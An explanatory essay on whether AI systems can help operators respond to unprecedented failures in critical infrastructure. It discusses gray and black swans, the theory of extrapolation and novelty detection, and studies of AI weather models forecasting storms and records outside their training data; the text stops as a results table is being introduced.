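# Can AI Systems Respond to Unprecedented Failures in Critical Infrastructure?

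## The question and its terms

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers health, safety or the working of society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. A 2022 European Union directive lists eleven sectors, from energy and drinking water to banking, food and space, as Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on how much independence AI should have in such systems. Most failures in these sectors are familiar, such as a tree falling on a power line or a pump wearing out, and staff follow a procedure written after an earlier failure. A few are unprecedented, meaning that they resemble nothing on record, so staff have no written procedure for them.

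Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps run many of these systems, mostly in the form of machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples. One common view is that AI is therefore nearly useless in rare emergencies, because software that learns from past situations can offer little guidance in an unprecedented one. On this view, such an emergency requires human experts who can combine knowledge from fields that normally have nothing to do with one another, such as metallurgy and network engineering.

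### Two claims in one

That view combines a claim about AI with a claim about people, and either could be true without the other.

An AI system's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations in the data it learned from. A situation unlike those is *out-of-distribution*. *Extrapolation* means applying a relationship learned from observed cases to cases beyond their range, as when a model trained on winters down to −5 °C estimates electricity demand at −15 °C. In testable form, the claim about AI is that when infrastructure fails in an out-of-distribution way, nothing an AI system extrapolates from past data improves the outcome.

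The fair way to judge whether an AI system improves the response to an emergency is to compare it with the same emergency without the AI. Operators might then work unaided, or they might use a *fallback*, a simple, pre-arranged safe action for moments when nobody can rely on a system to decide, such as cutting off one district to save the rest of a grid. An AI system could make many mistakes in a novel emergency and still improve the response, if operators who had it did better than operators who did not. A system that was right most of the time could still do net harm if it made highly confident errors at the worst moments.

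The claim about people is two claims, which its supporters rarely separate. The first is that experts succeed in unprecedented emergencies, and the second is that they succeed *because* they combine unconnected fields. If an operator saved a grid by spotting a familiar pattern, by cautious habit or by luck, that would support the first claim but not the second. Testing the second requires comparing people with wide knowledge to people who know one system very well.

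### Gray swans and black swans

The usual names for rare disasters come from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he gives a Black Swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and afterwards people construct explanations that make it look predictable. The book's glossary adds the "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", an event such as an earthquake or a stock market crash, which people can partly take into account but cannot fully describe or calculate precisely. Below, a *black swan* is a severe event that those responsible had not conceived of before it happened. A *gray swan* is a rare, severe event that people know to be possible but that is absent from the record.

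*Grey Swan Tropical Cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) estimates the probability of gray swans, which it defines as high-impact storms that history alone would not predict but that physical knowledge, together with historical data, may reveal. The method starts by scattering weak "proto-storms" over an ocean basin in a simulated climate. A physical model then calculates which of them grow and how strong they become, and a second model calculates how much water each one pushes onto the coast. The simulations produced tropical cyclones in the Persian Gulf, where none has ever been recorded, and put the chance of a storm surge of about 4 metres at Dubai at roughly one in 10,000 a year.

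Other researchers had already estimated storm surges at Cairns, Australia, by statistically extending the record of past storms. For a surge that comes once in 100 years on average, one such study gave about 1.3 metres and the physical simulation gave about 1.6. For the 1,000-year surge, the figures were 2.3 and 3.5 metres. The two methods nearly agreed close to the record but differed by more than a metre far beyond it. There is no direct check on the 1,000-year figures, but geological traces of ancient floods on that coast also point to the higher numbers. Both methods used computers, but the simulation included more physics, so "a computer model" should not be equated with "a summary of past cases".

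Lin and Emanuel also apply the term "gray swan" strictly. They exclude Hurricane Katrina because several studies had anticipated its effect on New Orleans, and Hurricane Sandy because its surge at the southern tip of Manhattan was 2.8 metres, against 4.0 metres for a hurricane in 1821. Many disasters seem unprecedented only because people compare them with a short record.

Taleb insists in a footnote that there is no objective Black Swan. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar idea into mathematical form by comparing a model of the world as it is with a model of the world as people perceive it. It defines a black swan as a combination of situation and action that has a small but nonzero probability in the actual world, zero probability in the perceived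 one, and a payoff that people overrate. Such an event can occur without any change in the world. The paper offers a definition and theorems rather than evidence of how often infrastructure fails this way, but it shows that whether an event is unpredictable can depend as much on the observer as on the event.

Anyone who calls an infrastructure emergency novel needs to specify to whom, because observers often know different things for mundane reasons. The manufacturer of a device may know of a quirk that the grid operator doesn't. Similarly, a failure may be unlike anything in the training data of an AI system that forecasts demand, yet be described in an accident report that a different AI system has read.

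### Unprecedented size and unconsidered cause

An event can be unprecedented in size alone. In February 2021, record cold in Texas pushed winter electricity demand to 69 gigawatts. A typical winter peak there was 57 gigawatts and an extreme one was 67, according to Kroposki (2025), *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from a US national laboratory. The level of demand was new, but its cause was well understood, since people turn on heaters in cold weather and heaters draw power. A forecasting model would therefore have to extend a known relationship beyond the range of its data, and the result may or may not be accurate.

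The same grid could fail on a mild day with ordinary demand. In this scenario, thousands of inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, have received a software update, and each one has passed its tests. A small dip in voltage makes every inverter adjust, each adjustment disturbs the inverters nearby, and within moments they are disconnecting in waves. Until the dip, every quantity on the operators' screens is within its historical range. The operators have no past trend to extrapolate, because nobody had thought to plot one inverter's behaviour against another's.

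That case is invented, but failures of this kind do happen. Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues (2020), in *AI and Critical Systems*, identify interactions between components as a frequent source of faults in critical systems, and add that design errors arise in these interactions especially when new products bring changes. A severe storm can also trigger an interaction that nobody had considered, so that operators have to deal with the storm and the unfamiliar fault at once.

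Performance on one kind of event is a poor guide to performance on the other. If a demand model stays accurate at 69 gigawatts, that shows it can extend a relationship it already had, but it isn't evidence about whether any AI system would have identified the inverters as a possible cause.

### Responders and investigators

*Real-time response* means recognising, containing and recovering from a failure while it unfolds. Its four stages allow very different amounts of time.

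- **Noticing** that something is wrong, and that it is not one of the usual things. Even regular weather can set off a great many alarms in a control room, as Kroposki points out, so the odd signal arrives in a crowd.
- **Diagnosing** enough of the problem to choose an action.
- **Acting** to contain the damage.
- **Restoring** service.

On a power grid, a disturbance can spread in less than a second. Sharma and Pursiainen leave millisecond balancing to automatic systems, arguing that people are physically too slow for it. When a fault develops more gradually, as when a line overloads, operators may have some minutes to diagnose it and act. Restoration after a large blackout takes hours or days, and Sharma and Pursiainen want a person to approve its high-consequence steps in advance. In other systems the timing differs, and contamination in a water supply may leave days for diagnosis. But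 no human expert takes part in the first decisive moments of an emergency when they last less than a second, so the claim about experts can only concern the stretches that are slow enough for people to think.

*Forensic investigation* is a different job from response, though people easily confuse the two. It means establishing from evidence, usually after the event, what caused a failure. Investigators look for the *root cause*, the underlying fault that set off the failure, as distinct from its visible effects. They may have months to work, can collect recordings from every company involved, and can bring in a specialist from another field if needed. A wrong hypothesis only delays them. A control-room responder must decide immediately from partial readings, but often does not need the root cause, because an operator can disconnect a malfunctioning part of the network without knowing why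 it is failing.

People who say that unprecedented emergencies call for cross-disciplinary experts tend to confuse responding to an emergency with investigating it afterwards. Explanations that combine several fields usually come from investigations. They seem obvious once they are public, which is Taleb's third attribute. People can then easily imagine that a clever enough person in the control room would have seen the answer at the time. Sharma and Pursiainen cite research on crises in which cause and effect become clear only afterwards, and on others that stay unintelligible even in hindsight. An investigator's success is therefore weak evidence of what responders can do. Likewise, an AI system that finds the cause of an outage in last month's logs may not be able to find it during the outage.

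### What AI does in infrastructure in 2026

Most AI in infrastructure has no authority to make decisions in an emergency. Electric utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the operator of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations in real time. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more tools of that sort. Fault detection is an older use, and Laplante and colleagues reported gains in diagnosing electrical faults in 2020. Drones and robots now inspect transmission towers, pipelines and tunnels. Some systems also control equipment automatically, within limits that engineers set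 in advance.

Grid operators are cautious about AI. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the large US grid operator PJM, lists many things AI tools could do, from planning outages to assessing the health of transformers. The only tool Khan describes as already in use helps staff review applications to connect new power plants. Khan says of the others, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

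Part of the reason is that operators cannot always check the software. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Security agencies from seven countries list drift among the risks in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the computers that run physical equipment. Drift occurs when a model of an industrial process gradually stops matching the process. Slow, ordinary changes can therefore take a plant outside a model's training distribution without any emergency.

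Nearly all of these uses involve *trained predictors*. A demand forecaster, for example, takes a fixed set of inputs, such as temperature, hour and day of the week, and returns a number. It cannot take a fault in inverter software into account if that software is not among its inputs. A *large language model*, by contrast, is an AI model that has learned from very large amounts of text, and often images and code, and can answer questions and reason in words. Given tools and a goal, it becomes an *AI agent*, which works in steps. It can read the inverter's manual, run a grid simulator, compare the result with the measurements and try another hypothesis.

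Both kinds of system learn from the past, so the common view seems to apply to both, but a language model learns from a much broader range of material. This includes physics textbooks, equipment manuals and accident reports from other industries, which cover many of the unconnected fields that human experts are supposed to draw on. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can connect these fields usefully during a real failure, because the fact that it learned from data doesn't settle the question.

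### Two positions

Laplante and colleagues, writing in 2020 before operators had today's language models, were optimistic. They expected the use of AI in critical systems to rise significantly within five years, and thought the public "may be ready" to accept fully autonomous systems in place of ones under human supervision. They also expected networks to reconfigure themselves around outages and AI to isolate the root causes of faults. For unexpected conditions, they proposed that a model should recognise when it lacks confidence, then consult other models or tell human operators to take over. This works only if the model can detect that it can't handle the situation, which is hard in an emergency whose cause nobody had considered. They also thought that a single tragic disaster might bring calls to restrict AI severely. The use of AI has spread since then, as they expected, but Khan's remark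 shows that at least one major grid operator is still far from the full autonomy they forecast.

Sharma and Pursiainen come closest to defending the claim about AI. They argue that designers typically build AI to handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but cascading failures often exceed what the AI can represent, above all when they come from risks that no one had imagined. With no adequate rule for the situation, the AI may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat its earlier response or behave erratically. Because infrastructures depend on one another, with electricity and communications at the centre, the error can spread between them. Sharma and Pursiainen do not expect better technology to solve this, since they hold that surprise is inherent in systems this complex. In their account, AI helps more before and after a crisis than during one.

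Sharma and Pursiainen make a conceptual argument and test no AI system. Their central step is to infer that a system cannot represent an event because the event was not in its data. This inference is persuasive for a demand forecaster, but it needs further support for an agent that can read a manual and run a simulation, and they give none. They do not claim that AI offers no guidance in a crisis, since they grant that it helps people make sense of events.

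They also don't share the common view's confidence in experts. Under stress, they write, people misjudge more, attend to less and tolerate less complexity, so neither AI nor human judgement is enough alone. They favour a division of labour, with four degrees of human oversight to suit different tasks. They think people are still better at interpreting context, weighing values and reframing a problem. But they also write that people improvise in a crisis by drawing selectively on *past* repertoires and imagining alternatives from there. If that is right, human experts extrapolate too, and the difference between them and AI must be in how well each does it.

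## What theory says about reasoning beyond past data

People and AI systems face the same difficulty when they extrapolate, because a pattern in past data may not hold outside the range of that data. Suppose a utility has demand records for temperatures from 15 °C down to −5 °C. In those records, demand rises by 1 gigawatt for each degree of cooling and reaches 55 gigawatts at −5 °C. Suppose also that below −5 °C the heat pumps in many homes switch to electric coils, which draw far more power, so each further degree adds 3 gigawatts. Demand at −15 °C would then be 85 gigawatts, but a forecast that extended the recorded trend would give 65.

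Both rules fit every observation the utility has, and a million more observations from the same range would fit both equally well. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence is compatible with several theories that disagree about something nobody has observed. A forecaster who answers 65 is assuming that the line continues beyond the observed range, which the records alone cannot establish.

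*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) points out that regions without data contain no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs an extra assumption. This applies to every method of learning from data. Neural networks assume almost nothing about the process that produced their data, which makes them very good at filling gaps between observations but leaves their behaviour arbitrary outside the range of those observations.

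Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, propose a way to measure how much an assumption limits predictions beyond the data. Their measure is the largest possible gap, at a distance δ past the data, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree perfectly on the data. If the assumption is that the relationship is a straight line, the gap is zero, because the data determine the whole line. If it is only that the output never changes faster than L per unit of input, the gap is 2Lδ. If it is only that the relationship never reverses direction, the gap is infinite, because the curve can rise arbitrarily steeply as soon as the data end.

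In the demand example, if demand changes by at most 3 gigawatts per degree, it could be anywhere from 25 to 85 gigawatts at −15 °C. Assuming also that colder weather never lowers demand narrows the range to between 55 and 85 gigawatts. This forecast accurately reflects the uncertainty, but an operator deciding how many power plants to keep ready would want a narrower range.

Even so, extrapolation is common. When a model has many inputs, most new cases lie outside the region that its training cases enclose, as Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) note in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*. A grid model with hundreds of measurements may never receive the same combination twice. In this geometric sense, much of the AI now in use extrapolates constantly, and a lot of it works. Whether it works in a given case depends on whether the model's assumptions still hold there.

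### What models do past the edge of their data

Every learning method makes some prediction for cases outside its training data, whether or not anyone chose how it should. Methods that average many decision trees typically repeat the value for the nearest training case. If the highest electricity demand in its training data were 67 gigawatts, such a model could not have forecast the 69 gigawatts that Texas reached in 2021.

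In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a common type of neural network whose units pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. They found that outside the training range, the networks' predictions quickly become straight lines along any direction leading away from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and saw it in experiments with deeper ones, where a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. The networks therefore failed to continue curves such as squares, square roots and waves. They could continue a straight-line relationship, but only if the training data varied in every direction. When one input had been constant throughout training, errors were much larger.

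A straight-line extrapolation can still have the wrong slope. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks on the lowest quarter of one air pollutant's readings to predict another pollutant, varying the number of layers and the random starting point. The networks performed comparably inside the training range, but their predictions outside it varied widely. An operator with only one of those networks could not have told from its accuracy on past data whether it would predict well outside that range.

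Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolated better when the researchers built the curved part of the problem in by hand. In one task, a network had to predict how objects move under each other's gravity. Given only masses, positions and velocities, it did poorly on masses and distances outside its training data. The researchers then computed the gravitational term for each pair of objects and supplied that as an input. The network could in principle have worked this term out from the original inputs, but now it only had to learn a straight-line relationship, and it extrapolated much better. These were small networks with one task each, and today's systems are very different. But the experiment shows that the range of the data and the knowledge in the model are separate things, though people often confuse them.

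### Which assumptions can carry an extrapolation

Physical laws are the strongest candidates for reasoning beyond past data, because the evidence for them comes from far outside the case at hand. Lin and Emanuel's storm simulations could produce cyclones in the Persian Gulf because the physics of storms does not depend on whether one has happened there. But relying on theory can introduce bias. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026), models constrained by theory were biased on familiar ships, though they generally transferred better to unfamiliar ones than models that learned only from data, which did well on familiar ships but failed on the rest. A correct law can also be incomplete. A power-line simulator that obeys the laws of electricity perfectly will still miss a fault in inverter software that nobody included in the simulation.

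Causal knowledge can also help forecasters predict conditions outside their records. A forecaster might learn that demand is high in January, or that cold makes people turn on heaters. Both explain past demand almost equally well, but only the second correctly predicts high demand in an unusually cold April. Methods that assume a causal structure can establish when the data determine an answer beyond their range, but according to *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026), they do not quantify the error. They also fail when the causal structure changes, for example when a new device links two things that used to be independent.

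Smoothness is a weaker and very common assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that a curve bends no more sharply outside the data than it did inside. They then calculate the highest and lowest values the curve could take, which gives a forecast range that widens with distance from the data. This assumption fails at a threshold, such as the temperature at which water freezes in a pipe. However, *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions* reports that extrapolating across such an abrupt change can be feasible without any observations near it, and derives an upper limit on how the error grows with the distance between the training data and the change.

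A method can rely fully or only partly on an assumed shape for the relationship it is estimating. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) describes a simulation with only ten training cases and a target outside the region they enclose. When the true relationship was a straight line, relying fully on the straight-line assumption gave the smallest error. The paper argues that when the relationship is curved, a little extrapolation may help but a lot may do great harm. In a real emergency, nobody knows beforehand which kind of relationship they are dealing with.

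Shen and Meinshausen's own method gets some of its information about the unseen region from noise. If the official thermometer reads −5 °C while some neighbourhoods are at −8 °C, and heaters respond to the local temperature, the records for "−5 °C" already contain some information about what happens at −8 °C. When the random variation enters before the response, and the response never reverses direction, the method provably recovers the relationship as far beyond the data as the variation reaches, which is three degrees in this example. On the air pollution data, its predictions stayed close for some distance past the edge of the data and then drifted moderately. If the noise enters after the response, as measurement error does, the theorem no longer applies. In one such case they analysed, the method produced roughly a straight line.

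For infrastructure the most interesting assumption may be that the new situation is a recombination of known parts. Šola and colleagues study a model that has seen each factor acting alone and must predict several acting together, such as two drugs whose combination nobody has tested. They prove that this is possible if three things hold:

- the factors combine through a weighted sum, which then passes through a curve;
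- random variation enters before the curve, as in Shen and Meinshausen's method, and always pushes the outcome in one direction;
- each factor stays within the range already observed for it.

In the previous section's invented example, each inverter had passed its tests alone, so engineers had this kind of single-factor data. But the failure was a feedback loop among the inverters, and such a loop is not guaranteed to have the form the theorem requires. To know how the whole system would behave, the engineers would also have needed to know how the inverters affect one another.

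### Putting a number on an event nobody has seen

For events that are unprecedented only in size, statisticians have a well-tested tool. Under weak conditions, values above a high threshold follow roughly the same family of curves whatever process produced them, much as averages tend towards a bell curve. If X is the quantity, u the threshold and y the distance above it, then

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

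The left side is the chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than y. The scale σ describes how far above the threshold such values typically go, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the chance of still larger values falls. If ξ is negative, there is a fixed upper limit, and if it is positive, very large values remain possible.

For a river that passes its flood threshold once a year on average, with σ = 1 metre, the formula gives the probability that a flood above the threshold exceeds it by at least 5 metres. With ξ = −0.1, the probability is about 0.001, or one such flood in roughly 1,000 years. It rises to 0.007, or one in 150 years, as ξ approaches zero, and to 0.031, or one in 32 years, with ξ = 0.2. A small difference in the shape of the tail therefore changes the estimated risk 32-fold.

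There is seldom enough data to determine which shape is right. Engelke and colleagues explain that the calculation uses only the few observations above the threshold, however long the full record. With one flood a year for 50 years, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14, so all three values could easily be compatible with the same river. The method also assumes that future floods come from the same distribution as past ones, but a warming climate or a new dam upstream would change that distribution.

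If the event has never happened, there is a simpler bound. Suppose its yearly probability is p and the years are independent. The chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n years without the event give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. After 50 years the bound is 6% a year, and an event with that probability has a better than 80% chance of happening within the next 30 years. A utility would need 3,000 years without the event to bring the bound down to one in 1,000 a year.

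Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thoroughly anyone looked for them, a question that applies equally to a utility that never logged its near misses. Pooling the records of 100 similar utilities, with 50 years each, would lower the bound to 0.06% if those records were independent and still relevant. They would be neither if all the utilities had recently installed the same faulty software.

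The rule also limits what testing can establish about an AI system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "black swan" for a rare input that makes an AI system misbehave catastrophically. Such an input may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in use. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, even if the tests resemble real use.

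Neither calculation covers a cause that nobody has considered. The tail formula extends the distribution of one measured quantity, and the inverter failure was not an extreme value of temperature, demand or anything else on the operators' screens. The rule of three requires a defined event and stable conditions. If the event is defined as "a large blackout from any cause", the rule covers unknown causes too, as long as the grid has not changed. But new software resets the count of relevant quiet years to zero, and a bound on all blackouts together does not help operators identify which kind they are facing.

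### Recognising that a situation is new

A system that cannot solve a new problem might still detect that the problem is new and hand over to a person or a fallback. Most detection methods measure either how far a trained model's internal representation of an input is from those of its training examples, or how uncertain its classification of the input is among the categories it knows.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures novelty. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that separates the two. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method scored 0.537 at flagging the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the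 network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them. Similarly, a classifier that sorts faults into failed lines and failed transformers might confidently label a software fault as one of the two.

Bigger models and more data did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues also trained a separate detector on examples of the novelty it was supposed to find, an advantage it would not have in practice. Even that detector could not cleanly separate the hardest cases, because the model's internal descriptions lacked the necessary information. Choosing the most useful features for one kind of novelty improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the choice did not carry over to other kinds.

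An alternative is to make a model less confident the further an input is from its training data. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) does this by tracking the distance between each new input and its training examples. This helps when a new situation produces inputs far from those examples. Another popular method, conformal prediction, uses a model's errors on held-back cases to set an error margin. As Engelke and colleagues explain, the method cannot guarantee a confidence level that is too high for the number of held-back cases. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 cases from the same distribution as future ones.

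A better detector cannot solve this problem in general. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm trained only on normal examples is guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as the examples increase, if the novel cases can be anything. One reason is that normal and novel cases can overlap. A voltage dip caused by a falling branch, for example, might look the same on the screen as one caused by a new software fault. Under some further conditions, the result holds even when the two never overlap. This is another case of underdetermination, since any finite set of normal examples is compatible with many different boundaries between normal and novel.

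In the same paper, Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable under certain restrictions, for instance when the novel images in a collection differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm" and that different settings need different detectors.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves one of the earlier group's conjectures. It shows that detection can be impossible even under a looser standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Under that standard, however, detection is learnable if novel cases always lie at least some fixed distance from normal ones, or if the two don't overlap and the probabilities vary smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because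 real data often have such properties.

This result helps mainly with one kind of infrastructure emergency, in which a commonly measured quantity moves far outside its past range. Record cold is an example, since a thermometer and a list of past minimums are enough to detect it. In the inverter failure, however, every reading was within its usual range until the dip. A detector that monitored how readings vary together might catch such a fault, but only if the fault disturbed a pattern that the detector tracked.

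Real systems also change while the detector is running. Engineers could let the detector recalibrate itself on live data to keep up with ageing equipment, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a proof that, in unlabelled data, a gradual change in normal operation can be impossible to distinguish from a growing share of abnormal cases. A detector that adapts to everything may therefore come to treat the early stages of a failure as normal, while one that never adapts will raise more and more false alarms, which matter a great deal when true novelty is rare.

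### The limits apply to people too

These arguments apply to people as well as machines. An engineer who had only the utility's demand records could not choose between 65 and 85 gigawatts either. The theorems on detection cover any procedure that uses normal examples to reach a verdict, including human judgment. Experts do better because they have more than the records to draw on. They may know how heat pumps work, remember a similar event elsewhere, or have a sense of which readings belong together. These are also assumptions, and they can be wrong. For example, a veteran operator's sense of how the grid behaves comes from past conditions, which may no longer hold.

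Xu and colleagues note that people extrapolate well in many tasks, such as arithmetic with numbers of any size. People can do this arithmetic because they have learned a rule that holds for all numbers, and a pocket calculator with the same rule can do it too. So the theory implies no general advantage for people or AI. Whichever has the better assumptions for the case at hand should extrapolate better, and only experiments can show which that is.

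The theorems also leave out the fact that responders in a control room can collect new data. An operator who suspects the inverters are at fault can disconnect one group of them and watch what happens. After that, the question is no longer entirely outside the data. Unlike a demand forecaster that returns one number, an AI agent could propose the same test or run it first in a simulator, although a simulator contains only the mechanisms its builders included.

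It is hard even to establish that an event lies outside a large language model's training data, since that data may describe a cause that is new to the utility. Xu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that training on large amounts of unlabelled data might lead a model to represent similar things in similar ways, so that some cases that seem unfamiliar fall within the range of its training data. The model might then represent an oscillation among inverters as a variant of feedback in an amplifier. Whether the oscillation is novel would depend on how the model represents it as well as on what the training data contains.

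*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even for weather models, whose training periods are public, the same record-breaking event is further outside some models' training data than others'. Researchers can remove the strongest storms from a weather model's training set and test the effect, but they cannot easily remove every trace of a type of failure from the text a language model learned from. This makes pure extrapolation harder to measure in language models. That difficulty matters less to a utility dealing with a failure, because a cause the model has read about is as useful as one it worked out, provided that the model suggests it in time and identifies how the present case differs.

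## Weather models tested on storms and records they had not seen

AI's performance on gray swans has been measured best in weather forecasting. Forecasters predict conditions across the globe several times a day and learn within days whether they were right. The training periods of most AI weather models are public, so researchers can pick out later events that were more extreme than any in those periods. They can also compare AI with physics-based models, which forecast the same events by solving the equations for how air moves.

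Infrastructure operators rely on these forecasts. A grid operator uses the expected temperature to decide how many power plants to have ready. A dam operator may release water before a storm to make room in the reservoir, and officials need a few days to evacuate a coast. If a model is accurate on ordinary days but its forecast is 5 °C too warm for a record freeze, the grid may run short of power when demand is highest.

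Most AI weather models forecast in steps. The model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state a few hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. It learns to do this mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models generally get their starting conditions from physics-based systems too (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026). The tests below therefore concern only forecasting next week's weather from today's, which AI models learn to do from examples and physics-based models do by calculation.

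### Removing the strong storms from the record

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that is fairly cheap to train. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

- the complete data;
- the data without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
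- the data with equally many moments removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five copies of the model on each version of the training data, each from a different random start, for a total of 25 models. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, defined as storms whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Each model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather, so each version of the training data produced 255 forecasts per storm.

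One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day. The models trained on the complete data predicted this strengthening about a day late. Almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5, as did almost all of those from the models trained with random data removed. The models trained without strong tropical cyclones all predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly. Their forecast pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong. Sun and colleagues call such false negatives the worst type of error for anyone who has to make a critical decision.

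Forecasts of the other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began before the storm reached the withheld range, the models tracked its growth for about a day, but the predicted growth then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, where their training data ended. If the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

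The random deletions rule out a simple shortage of data as the cause. Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem, because all three groups of models were about equally accurate on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones. A weather service that chose a model by its average accuracy could easily have picked one trained without any strong cyclones.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Training on low pressures from storms outside the tropics did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones, but training on strong tropical cyclones from other oceans did. The models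 whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean predicted strengthening for every test storm there, and many of those forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the models trained on the full data.

In a real cyclone, the wind and the pressure around the centre balance each other. Forcing FourCastNet's forecasts to obey this physical constraint might do little to improve them for unseen storms. The forecasts violated the balance, but they did so about as badly when the model had the complete training data and predicted strong storms fairly well.

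FourCastNet is only one model, and an old one by 2026. Sun and colleagues expect other models that learn the same way to have the same weakness, but they did not train any others. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) is consistent with that expectation. It simulated a 2017 atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) that hit the area of Oroville Dam in California as if it had occurred in a warmer climate. A model with FourCastNet's type of network lost almost all of the effect of the warming within 24 hours. The study compared the model with a physics-based simulation, since nobody can observe a storm in a future climate.

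*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a system that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, and the system still produced storms more extreme than any in its training data. However, they had instructed it to generate extreme storms. The system could help engineers estimate how bad a flood might get, but forecasters have a different problem because they must recognise that tomorrow's storm will be extreme.

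### A year of broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used actual record-breaking weather from 2020. For each calendar month at each point on a grid covering the world's land except Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. The number of separate events was much smaller, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

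The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate. But HRES was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event beat the old record, as if something capped the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

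The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. A utility that consulted all three would have had less protection than three independent forecasts could give. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), they recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel, since underestimates could delay or prevent warnings.

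The size of the errors depends heavily on which data the forecasts are compared with. Van Velthoven and colleagues, whose study of record-breaking weather is discussed in the previous section, tested the same AI models for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records defined by data up to 2019. They measured errors against both ERA5 and ECMWF's *analysis*, its estimate of the weather when each forecast begins. The table gives root mean square errors, which weight large misses more heavily, for forecasts two days ahead. For each type of record, both rows cover the same cases.

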